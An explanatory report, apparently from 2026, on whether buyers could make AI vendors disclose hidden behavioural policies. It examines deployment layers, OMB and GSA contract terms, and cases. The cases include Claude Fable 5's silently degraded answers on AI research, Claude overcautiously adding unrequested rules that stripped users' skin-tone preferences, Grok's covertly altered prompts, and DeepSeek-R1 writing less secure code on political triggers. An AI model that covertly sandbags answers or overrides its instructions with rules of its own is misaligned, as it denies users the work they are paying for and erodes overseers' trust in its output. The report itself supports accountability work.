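# Could buyers require vendors to disclose hidden behavioral policies in AI models?

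## What a hidden behavioral policy is and where it sits in a deployed system

A hidden behavioral policy is a rule that a vendor builds into a deployed AI system to change its behavior under some condition, without the buyer or user being able to tell when the rule is applied. The condition, or trigger, could be a topic, a type of customer, or a particular phrase. Examples include "If the user asks about designing AI chips, give a weaker answer" and "When two products are equally good, mention our partner's first". Most conditional rules in AI products are more ordinary than these, and many exist to keep people from getting help with weapons or break-ins. Those rules are also hidden if the buyer or user cannot tell when they are applied.

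Vendors have many places to put such rules, because a customer buys more than a model. A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and used to compute probabilities for the next word or piece of a word in a text. The vendor also runs other software around the model that screens, redirects and edits requests and responses. Camargo (2026) sums this up in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* as "Model ≠ Deployed System", meaning that anyone who tests a commercial service tests the whole system and may blame the model for something the surrounding software did.

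Several companies may own parts of a deployed system. A June 2026 draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, separates four roles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A developer trains the model, an operator (typically a cloud company) hosts and serves it, an integrator adapts it to a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product to the agency. One firm can fill all four roles. When different firms fill them, each can add a rule that the others never see. A reseller that only passes the product along usually sees no more than the buyer does.

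### One request, stage by stage

Suppose an analyst at a government agency pastes in the code of a login page and asks for its security weaknesses.

The request may first go through a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers. Its label can trigger a refusal or another intervention, such as a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a different and usually weaker model. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model through its answers, and for frontier AI development. Anthropic wrote that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, so a harmless question like the analyst's could well trigger one. The developer knows what the classifier flags and how sensitive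 it is. A cloud host may know only that it runs. The buyer and the end user see a refusal, or a notice if the vendor sends one.

The service also adds a system prompt to the request. These instructions come before the user's text and tell the model how to behave. A conditional rule in a system prompt is an ordinary sentence, such as "if the user mentions a competitor, change the subject". Both developers and integrators can write such rules, and the end user normally doesn't see them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, notes that some providers advise companies building on their models to have the model decline requests for the prompt.

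These prompts are mostly routine. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, merged four public collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 vendors; 376 of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed. By their rough automatic count, 58% of the words dealt with tools and protocols and about 5% with safety policy. For five Claude models, they also compared the prompt Anthropic publishes with a leaked one. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. They could not verify the leaks, and the extra text was mostly instructions about tools. But if the leaks are accurate, a buyer who read the published prompt would have seen less than a sixth of the instructions in force.

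The system next chooses a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a router that picked between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated intent. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model and resented the lack of control. Microsoft offered a router for the same family on Azure, so the routing rule can belong to the host as well as to the developer. Routing can save money because easy questions do not need an expensive model, but it could also send one class of customers to a weaker model. Only the company running the router would know, unless the response names the model that produced it.

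The weights then largely determine the response, and they can carry conditional behavior of their own, because training can teach a model to respond one way on one topic and another way everywhere else. Nobody can read such a rule in the weights the way they can read a line in a prompt. The developer knows about the rule if it trained the rule in on purpose or if testing happened to reveal it. A cloud host has the weights file but is otherwise hardly better placed than the buyer to know about the rule.

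The vendor can also alter the model's internal computation while it runs. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the serving software adds to the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes to produce each word) to shift its behavior in a particular direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT, trains a small set of added or selected weights to change the model's behavior without fully retraining it. The software can load a set of added weights, called an adapter, only for flagged requests. Neither method adds text to the prompt that a user could extract. The company that runs the model can see both methods, but the buyer can't.

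A lighter method acts on the probabilities just before the system picks a word. In Camargo's notation, slightly simplified, the service replaces the model's own probability P(w) for each word w with

P′(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(λ·s(w)),

where s(w) is a score that the vendor's rule gives the word and λ sets how strongly the rule applies. Say a model would name either of two accounting packages with equal probability. If the rule adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to one of them, the odds become two to one, and that package turns up in two thirds of the answers. The other still appears in a third of them, so nothing looks blocked. Camargo calls the undisclosed commercial version "Probability Placement", and presents it as something the technology allows, with illustrative figures.

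Last, an output filter, often another classifier, checks the draft answer and can block it, cut it short or send it back for rewriting. The analyst can see when an answer has been blocked, but a rewritten answer looks like any other. The text carries no record of which stages processed it unless someone upstream attached one.

The analyst also cannot work this out from the answers alone, as a short proof by Camargo shows. For any pattern of answers Q that a service might show, and any model P that gives at least some probability to everything in Q, a rule that sets λ·s(w) = log(Q(w)/P(w)) turns P into exactly Q. A different model, trained to produce Q with no added rule, would look the same from outside. So a test that uses only inputs and outputs may well show that a service favors one supplier, but it cannot show whether the training or a rule added later is responsible. Camargo admits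 that the proposition is deliberately simple, and it no longer applies once the tester has inside access or a trustworthy proof of what code is running. A buyer who only wants the behavior to stop may not care which layer causes it. The layer matters when four companies share the system and each can blame the others, and also because a vendor can rewrite a prompt overnight.

A buyer's exposure to hidden policies also depends on where the model runs. In March 2026 the Pentagon, then in litigation with Anthropic, told a court that the company could "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations, a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replied in an April filing, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that it has no visibility into a model and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed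 it, and that the Pentagon can test models beforehand. If that is right, the vendor cannot quietly change a router or a prompt in the middle of an operation, but the buyer still depends on those tests to find anything that training put into the weights before delivery. A customer who uses a model on the vendor's servers is in a weaker position, since the vendor can alter any stage at any time.

### What the vendor knows, and when the user finds out

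A disclosure requirement can cover only what the vendor knows, and a model can learn conditional behavior that the vendor neither chose nor noticed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case. OpenAI had trained its models to support a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select, and the training unintentionally rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. OpenAI could not have disclosed this behavior before investigating it. Afterwards, it added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to limit mentions of goblins. That instruction was a deliberate policy, which a vendor could disclose in one line.

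The boundary between the two therefore moves as vendors investigate. This gives vendors an incentive not to look, because a company that never looks has less to report. A list that was complete on the day of sale can also be out of date a month later, even if the product hasn't changed.

A vendor can disclose a rule before purchase without giving notice when the rule acts, or give notice without prior disclosure. Anthropic disclosed the first version of Fable 5's safeguards against frontier AI development but did not notify users when they acted. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the original wording of the 319-page system card, under which the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would weaken the model's answers by changing the prompt, adding a steering vector or applying PEFT, among other methods. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03%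 of traffic. A careful buyer could have learned from the document that the rule existed, but an engineer looking at a poor answer could not have known whether the rule had produced it or the model had just done badly.

Anthropic reversed that choice within days. Under the revised version, the company's own apps tell the user which model took over, while its programming interface by default blocks the request and returns a refusal category. Someone using a product built on that interface finds out only if the product's maker passes the message on. Such notice helps the person about to rely on an answer, who has often never seen the contract, whereas a disclosure document helps the official choosing between vendors.

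### Why buyers would care, and why they might succeed

The simplest reason for buyers to want disclosure is reliability. If an agency tests a strong model and later receives some answers from a weaker one without notice, it may spend weeks looking for the fault in its own work. Buyers can also learn little about how a system will behave from the model's name. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, have the same weights but differ in their safeguards.

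The security concern extends beyond the Pentagon's dispute with one company. GSA asked for comment on whether its draft clause addresses foreign ownership or control of models, where changes to a model "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" while the contracting company stays the same. Bias matters to a government buyer because its staff may rely on a slanted answer when deciding something about a citizen or a supplier, and the bias in the accounting example would be very hard for any single official to spot. Hidden policies could also be used to limit competition. Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. If a vendor enforced such a term by quietly giving worse help instead of openly refusing, the customer would keep paying for that help rather than go elsewhere.

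A legislature could order every vendor to disclose, but American disclosure laws face constitutional challenges. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, a modest demand. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued, arguing that the law forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law, though the law firm Jones Walker stressed that the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. By July the case was before a federal appeals court, where one brief in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026) defended the disclosures as regulation of commercial speech.

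A customer can set terms more easily, since a vendor who dislikes them can decline the sale. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that the US government has more power over its suppliers than any ordinary customer, because it is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and controls access to federal business. Her strongest precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products conformed. Other large buyers began to ask for the same documents, and vendors found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to keep a separate federal line, so the law changed the commercial market without regulating it.

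Agencies can act without a statute, either by making disclosure a condition of eligibility or by giving a better score to bidders who offer it. Tillipman thinks the softer, scoring approach is often more powerful at first, because firms adapt before anyone has announced a mandate. A flow-down, a term that the main contractor must impose on its own suppliers, can extend the requirement to a model developer that never signed a government contract. States have some of the same leverage. The Federation of American Scientists calls procurement "a core governance tool" for places where AI legislation is difficult, and *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, a commentary in Bloomberg Government, describes California's use of purchasing rules as faster than legislation.

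A buyer may be able to demand a document without being able to judge it. Tillipman concedes that agency purchasing teams generally lack the expertise and test environments to assess an advanced model themselves. Buying through intermediaries also weakens the buyer's position. According to a separate article in Lawfare, the rights available depend on who holds the contract and how the model reaches its users. Contractors may also challenge purchasing terms in court, as they have with the certifications on diversity programs that the government has demanded since 2025.

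### The comparison with software ingredient lists

The natural comparison for a disclosure form is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It too was a demand that vendors reveal what was inside a product, and it too came first through government purchasing. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from other countries issued in July 2026, calls an SBOM "a nested inventory" because each component can have components of its own. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used library, an organization with good SBOMs can search them and learn in minutes whether it is exposed. Under the guidance, whoever compiles an SBOM should state whether a missing required entry is unknown or deliberately withheld, a rule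 that would carry over very well to AI. SBOMs still matter in government purchasing. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) warned companies hoping to work on the Golden Dome missile-defense program to prepare bills of materials covering the whole supply chain.

The analogy's main weakness here is that an SBOM lists parts, whereas a behavioral policy is a rule about conduct. A suspicious customer with a copy of the software can run analysis tools to look for components the vendor left off the list, but a rule need not correspond to any component. Two services can contain the same weights, classifier and router and still treat the analyst's login page differently, because one vendor set the classifier's threshold lower or configured the router to send that agency's traffic somewhere else. CISA's guidance covers AI software and acknowledges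 that such systems may need further entries, but it adds none. An inventory that meets the guidance's minimum could name the classifier, its maker and its version, and the agency would still not know which questions trigger it.

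## Reported cases of behavior that users were not shown

The fullest public record of a hidden behavioral policy comes from the company that wrote the policy. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, page 13 of the system card describes a rule for requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many chips, and the design of those chips. Fable 5 would still answer such a request, but Anthropic would weaken the answer without telling the user.

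Anthropic had a similar rule for other subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology, but users would see a notice when it applied. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, according to the launch post, which the researcher Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

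The silent rule was meant to be much narrower. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect would have been negligible for nearly every customer, but a research group subject to the rule would have encountered it often. If the affected organizations sent only an average amount of traffic each, they accounted for at most 0.1% of the total, and roughly 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. Companies that build AI models probably send far more than the average, which would lower the share; at ten times the average, it would be about 3%.

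Anthropic did this because it feared speeding up its competitors. In a February 2026 risk report, it had worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards. It repeated this concern in the card but admitted that it was unsure how severe the risk was. The ban on competing models in its terms of service does little to stop a company willing to break it, and Anthropic wanted a limit that would work on such companies too.

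### The objections and the reversal

Readers of the card found the paragraph within hours and objected to it for quite different reasons. Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that an AI model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned", and that he could no longer trust the best model available in his own field. He did not dispute Anthropic's right to restrict the model, and called the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but consistent. He asked why Anthropic had not used the same kind of filter for AI research.

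Others saw a commercial motive. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who thought the rule had greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its top model for frontier research while holding back everyone else who tried. Disclosure would not resolve this objection, since a rule that favors the company that wrote it does so whether or not customers know about it.

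Researchers also worried that the rule could affect work unrelated to competing models. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led an Anthropic project to develop an AI scientist, imagined a model going "a bit dumb" on the AI part of Alzheimer's research. As worded, the rule did not cover such work. Anthropic had said that it targeted things like training infrastructure and would leave the vast majority of coding work alone. But nobody outside the company could check what the rule affected in practice. Understanding AI reported a stronger complaint from academics who benchmark models. A silent rule might lower a model's score on a test of AI research skills, and the testers would publish the lower score as a measure of the model's ability.

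Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, about a day and a half after the launch, and said requests about frontier model development would now get the same visible treatment as those about cybersecurity and biology. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologized.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces a statement in which the company also explained why it had not wanted to tell users about the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, which shows them exactly where the classifier's boundary lies. To withstand this, the vendor has to make the classifier cover many near variants of a forbidden request, which takes time to get right and catches more innocent requests. An invisible safeguard gives the attacker no such signal,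 so Anthropic could aim it narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives.

The argument is sound but limited, and visibility did have drawbacks. Anthropic warned of more false positives as it refined the new classifiers. The filters that had been visible from the start were already producing them. On the Wednesday after launch, Understanding AI's writer, Timothy Lee, was moved to the weaker model for asking "What is protein?", although Fable 5 answered the question normally a day later. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding tasks, hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore removed more than two thirds of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on that test.

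A buyer can at least measure a problem of that kind and complain about it, and a vendor can reduce it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A customer relying on the June description of the biology classifier would still have known which classifier was in use, but would have had a badly outdated idea of what triggered it.

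### Whether Anthropic disclosed the rule, and whether it ever ran

Press accounts of the episode conflict on points that matter for a disclosure duty. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model's documentation did not disclose the restriction, and that researchers had found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. The card's original wording, which Willison and Lambert both copied before Anthropic revised it, contradicts both statements. In it, Anthropic disclosed the restriction, stated that users would not see it, and added: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Anthropic introduced rerouting only with the correction, and did so openly.

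A fairer version of Engadget's complaint is that Anthropic disclosed the rule in one passage of a 319-page card, while the launch post, which many more people would read, described only the visible classifiers. A procurement officer who read the post and skimmed the card would have misunderstood how the product behaves.

Several writers also wrongly described the safeguard as something Anthropic had intended and then dropped, when it had in fact been running. Anthropic "had planned to" degrade answers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, and Understanding AI used similar words. In the revised card, Anthropic refers to "the version of these safeguards we launched" and states that it has since replaced them. Edwin Arbus, who works in Anthropic's communications team, confirmed in November that the company had applied safeguards that users could not see to some language-model research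 for the first two days after the launch, according to KIberblick's German report *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026). The 0.03% figure was a forecast made before release, so it does not measure how many requests the safeguard affected in those two days.

The revised system card is still dated June 9 on its cover, but a change log for June 11 records that Anthropic altered both the safeguards' behavior and their description. Anthropic also deleted a footnote on the alignment of models running under the old version, and removed the word "further" to make clear that these safeguards no longer differed in nature from the others. Both edits are in a passage on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers of its own accord. An engineer at one of those developers who saw a strangely poor answer on June 10 could not have told whether it came from Claude acting on its own or from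 company policy.

The log records the change but does not reproduce the deleted paragraph. A buyer who first opened the card on June 12 could learn that an earlier version had modified Claude's capabilities while it ran, but would have had to find the terms in the blogs. Buyers who want to rely on such documents need to keep dated copies.

One passage that Anthropic kept bears on whether outsiders could detect a rule like this. Early prototypes of the safeguard repeatedly caused a kind of reasoning failure that Anthropic had seen before and called "answer thrashing". The company treated this as a possible welfare problem and measured signs of distress until the version it launched showed no increase. Someone reading the model's reasoning could have noticed the failures in the early prototypes, but Anthropic had at least reduced them by launch.

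A duty to disclose at the time of purchase would have covered the Fable 5 rule, since Anthropic knew about it and wrote it down without being asked. A form in a standard place would have made the rule harder to miss. The form would also have been out of date within two days, though in this case the change benefited the customer. Outsiders then had little chance to compare the silent and visible versions, because a US export-control directive interrupted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

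### Accusations after the reversal

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it again limited the model's help with AI development, this time openly and by a different method. In the launch post, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), Anthropic explains that it took steps during training to hold back research skills that could most directly accelerate AI development. Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas such as optimizing low-level chip code and improving model architectures. The restriction is therefore in the weights. A customer can read about it beforehand but will not be told when it makes an answer worse.

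Late that month, some users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, claimed that Claude models would try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage", and said he had built a tool to hand such work to OpenAI's and Google's models. A developer known as Astropulse compared a model that Claude had looked after for 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. According to *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), Arbus replied to Schirano that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", and pointed to the limits set in training. In a statement carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026), Arbus added that Claude makes mistakes that other agents may spot, "but this isn't sabotage".

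The evidence for deliberate sabotage is weak. Astropulse's comparison involves one project and two different models, and a disclosed weakness in the relevant skills, an ordinary bug or a poor early decision would each produce the same results. Schirano reported that Claude, when confronted, would admit to a mistake without explaining it. Breunig argues that such an apology is not evidence of anything, which seems right, because a chatbot will often apologize when accused and has no reliable access to the reasons for its earlier output. But the denial is also hard to check. Breunig traces the lack of trust in Anthropic among people at the leading edge of AI work largely to the June decision, which gives people some reason to discount an assurance about what happens on Anthropic's servers.

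One of the November complaints came with better evidence and concerned matchmaking software rather than AI research. Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking service Keeper, had Google's Gemini 4 Neon audit code that Claude had worked on. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) reports his claim that Claude had added rules treating skin tone as a protected field, against the engineers' instructions. If a member marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, the software discarded the whole entry, including eye color. Keeper estimated that about 6.5% of the members who had written down preferences about looks had lost them this way. Anthropic attributed the behavior to overcaution.

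If Anthropic is right, this was a conditional behavior that it didn't know about and so could not have listed. Training had made Claude tend to avoid sorting people by race, which led it to make an edit that nobody had requested. Keeper could eventually find the edit because the code remained available for a second model to read line by line. Spoken advice to a matchmaker would have left nothing to audit.

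### Three cases from other vendors

People inside xAI twice changed the system prompt of its Grok chatbot without authorization. In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading it. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and the company removed it. On May 14, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated topics such as baseball. The next day, xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorization in the early morning to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock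 monitoring.

Ordinary users discovered both changes, in February because Grok would show its instructions and in May because its output was absurd. Somebody at xAI certainly knew, but if the company's account is true, the people who would have signed a disclosure form did not. A duty to disclose only at the time of purchase would not have covered the May change, which came after any form a buyer could have held. A duty to report changes might have revealed it, but only if xAI had already had the internal review it introduced afterwards.

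Within two months of publishing Grok's prompts, in early July 2025, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated. Grok then produced a series of antisemitic posts, some praising Hitler, and xAI removed the line. Anyone could see both edits in the public file, an improvement on February, when users had to get the chatbot to reveal its instructions. But on July 12 xAI blamed a different change, to code upstream of the bot, which it said had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including one to mirror the tone of the posts Grok was replying to. Readers of the public file could not confirm this explanation, or that the file matched the prompt in use at any given moment.

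A vendor that publishes its prompts voluntarily can leave parts out, choose which products to cover, and stop at any time. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and comparing them with leaked versions, if the leaks are genuine, suggests how much a published prompt can omit. For a buyer, publication is most useful as a dated record of when a rule's wording changed, but the buyer would still need a contract to require a complete record.

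OpenAI announced in advance that it would route sensitive conversations to a different model, but the change still surprised the people it affected. On September 2, 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI wrote that it would soon send some conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. In late September, subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o noticed that some of their replies came from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system. It routed each message separately, and ChatGPT would name the model in use if the user asked.

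The policy is defensible, since a slower model may handle a person in crisis better, and unlike Anthropic's fallback, it was not meant to give the user less. Users complained about being overruled without notice. Turley described the trigger as sensitive and emotional topics, which covers much more than acute distress; a subscriber mourning a pet might well set it off. A disclosure form would easily have covered this rule, because OpenAI had designed it and could have stated it in a sentence. Whether that sentence would have helped depends on how precisely OpenAI had to describe the trigger. An entry reading "some sensitive conversations" would have been true but left most subscribers just as surprised.

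It is not clear whether any policy was behind the behavior reported in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the model wrote less secure code when a prompt contained terms that are politically sensitive in China, even though the terms had no bearing on the programming. Without such terms, 19% of the code had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of attempts, sometimes after working out a full plan in its reasoning.

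CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's servers, prompts or filters, so the behavior it found came from the model itself. A customer of a closed model could not have established this. The test does not show whether DeepSeek intended the behavior. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold the state's political values, and CrowdStrike suggested that training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain words with something negative, with worse code as a side effect. DeepSeek may well have chosen the refusals and never noticed the insecure code. If so, it could have honestly disclosed that the model avoids certain political subjects, and a power company buying the model would have had no reason to connect that disclosure with the safety of its control software.

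### How common such policies are

Nobody can work out from these cases how many hidden policies exist. A rule tends to become public when the vendor writes it down, when it misfires in front of a large audience, or when researchers have the weights and happen to try the right words. A rule that works as intended, affects few requests and is never written down would not come to light in any of these ways. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out of its card, a buyer's spot checks would rarely have hit a rule that affected three requests in ten thousand, and the buyer would have taken the poor answers for ordinary failures. Grok's remarks about South Africa were obvious because the prompt was crude. A prompt that applied only when a user was already discussing the subject might have lasted for months.

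The record probably also makes candid vendors look worse than secretive ones, since Anthropic drew criticism by publishing. It can also overstate the number of hidden policies. The wave of accusations in November may have come from users who had learned to suspect a hidden policy, even though none existed. Even a careful count would depend on how well reporters had described each case. Someone tallying press coverage in June could have recorded the Fable 5 rule as an undisclosed switch to a weaker model, or left it out as a plan that Anthropic never carried out.

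## What government contracts already ask AI vendors to reveal

The US government already requires some disclosure from vendors when it buys AI, a practice that began because of a political dispute. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy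 for agencies, sent them both principles in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

The last clause of the neutrality principle lets a vendor sell the government a model with a political slant if users can easily find out about the slant. The order also told OMB to let vendors disclose such judgments by sharing a system prompt, specifications or test results. Had the order been in force in February 2025, an agency using Grok would have had good grounds to complain about the hidden prompt line that protected Elon Musk and Donald Trump. If xAI had included that line in the public file of prompts it promised that May, it could have responded that the line was available for anyone to read.

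That reply might not always work, because the exception refers to the end user. A contracting officer may receive documents during the bidding and never pass them on to the analyst who uses the model months later. A lawyer could fairly argue that a judgment described only in those documents is not readily accessible to the analyst, so on a strict reading, giving them to the buyer is not enough.

The neutrality principle is also limited to partisan or ideological judgments that a developer encoded on purpose. A rule that favors a partner's accounting software or gives competitors weaker help is commercial, so the vendor could keep it secret without breaching the principle. Unintended side effects are also excluded, even political ones. If DeepSeek never meant its model to write less secure code for prompts that mention Tibet, the principle does not apply to that code.

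### The two tiers in OMB's memo

M-26-04 applies to every large language model that an agency buys, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow it. Since December 11, 2025, agencies have had to require compliance with the two principles in every new solicitation for these models. Where practicable, they should also add this requirement to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them.

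Every solicitation must request four things from the vendor: the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product; the model, system or data cards; user resources such as tutorials and developer guides; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A general email inbox is enough for reporting. Large developers already publish most of this material, so an agency that requests only the minimum learns roughly what the public could download. The agency does not have to ask whether the product behaves differently for some topics or customers.

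An agency may ask for more when its planned use of the model calls for it. Several of the optional items come close to hidden behavioral policies:

- system-level prompts, particularly those that guide answers where information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation;
- the type of outputs that content moderation and safety filters restrict;
- any modification made to comply with the regulations of a foreign government;
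- controls that a vendor other than the developer has added, such as classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and filters.

The last item is the most useful because it covers most of the places where a vendor can put a rule, but it applies only to companies that sell someone else's model. A developer that sells its own model to an agency gets the vaguer question about restricted outputs, and could answer it truthfully with a word like "cybersecurity". The agency would not learn how sensitive the filter is or what a user receives when it triggers. The optional tier also has no item for a router or a fallback. An agency could add one, because OMB offers its items as examples, but OMB also tells agencies to keep such requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles. A contracting officer who wanted to know about commercial favoritism would have to explain how it relates to truth-seeking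 or neutrality.

Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. This limits a buyer worried about hidden rules less than it may seem, because nobody can find a rule by reading the weights. But having the weights can still help, since CrowdStrike needed them to trace DeepSeek-R1's insecure code to the model itself.

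Agencies often buy AI through a reseller or as part of a larger software product. OMB acknowledges in the memo that how much they can learn then depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate", and it tells agencies to take this into account when they decide how to apply the requirements. An agency that buys through a reseller may therefore have to accept less documentation than one that buys the same model from its developer.

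OMB says agencies should state in the contract that the requirements are material to the vendor's eligibility and payment. That statement supports ending the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and it could matter under the law on false claims. Agencies may also use the disclosures to compare bids if the solicitation says so. Tillipman expects this softer approach to work best at first, because a vendor who answers the optional questions well can win business from one who doesn't.

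OMB's memo only suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features, so a vendor that rewrites a prompt might not have to disclose the change. The memo also expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Contracts signed before then would presumably keep their terms, but agencies would no longer have to include such terms in new ones.

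### GSA's first draft

Agencies have to write their own contract language to carry out M-26-04. GSA tried to supply that language in a standard clause, 552.239-7001. It issued a draft on March 6, 2026, a revised draft on June 17, and the final text at the end of September.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), asked for far more than OMB had. If a system used reasoning, retrieval or agents to produce an answer, it had to summarize the steps between input and output, including "decision points" and "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale", and make the summary available to the government. Under this wording, a vendor that sent an agency's question to a cheaper model would have had to record the switch and explain why.

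GSA could also request documentation of the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", along with known biases. The draft defined biases broadly enough to include commercial considerations, advertising and endorsements. A rule to mention a partner's product first would have fitted this definition well, and better than it fits anything in OMB's memo. But the contractor had to supply only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". A vendor that had never described its rule in a document for customers could argue that it had nothing to supply.

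The draft also required contractors to notify the government within seven days of identifying a later change that materially increased bias, or that weakened safety guardrails, behavioral constraints, performance or truthfulness. The notice had to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor had evaluated it, and any new limitations. The government could run its own automated tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". That wording is valuable because a vendor could otherwise provide a clean copy of the model for testing and give the agency a different one. GSA did not have to reveal its test questions or methods.

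One provision in the draft went beyond disclosure and would have barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although GSA added that this did not require retraining. The Pentagon was then in court with Anthropic over limits the company placed on its models, and the provision would have settled such a dispute in the government's favor. It could have backfired as a remedy for hidden policies. A vendor that strongly objected to a use could not have refused openly, which users notice, but the draft did not ban deliberately poor answers as clearly.

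### What the sellers said they could not supply

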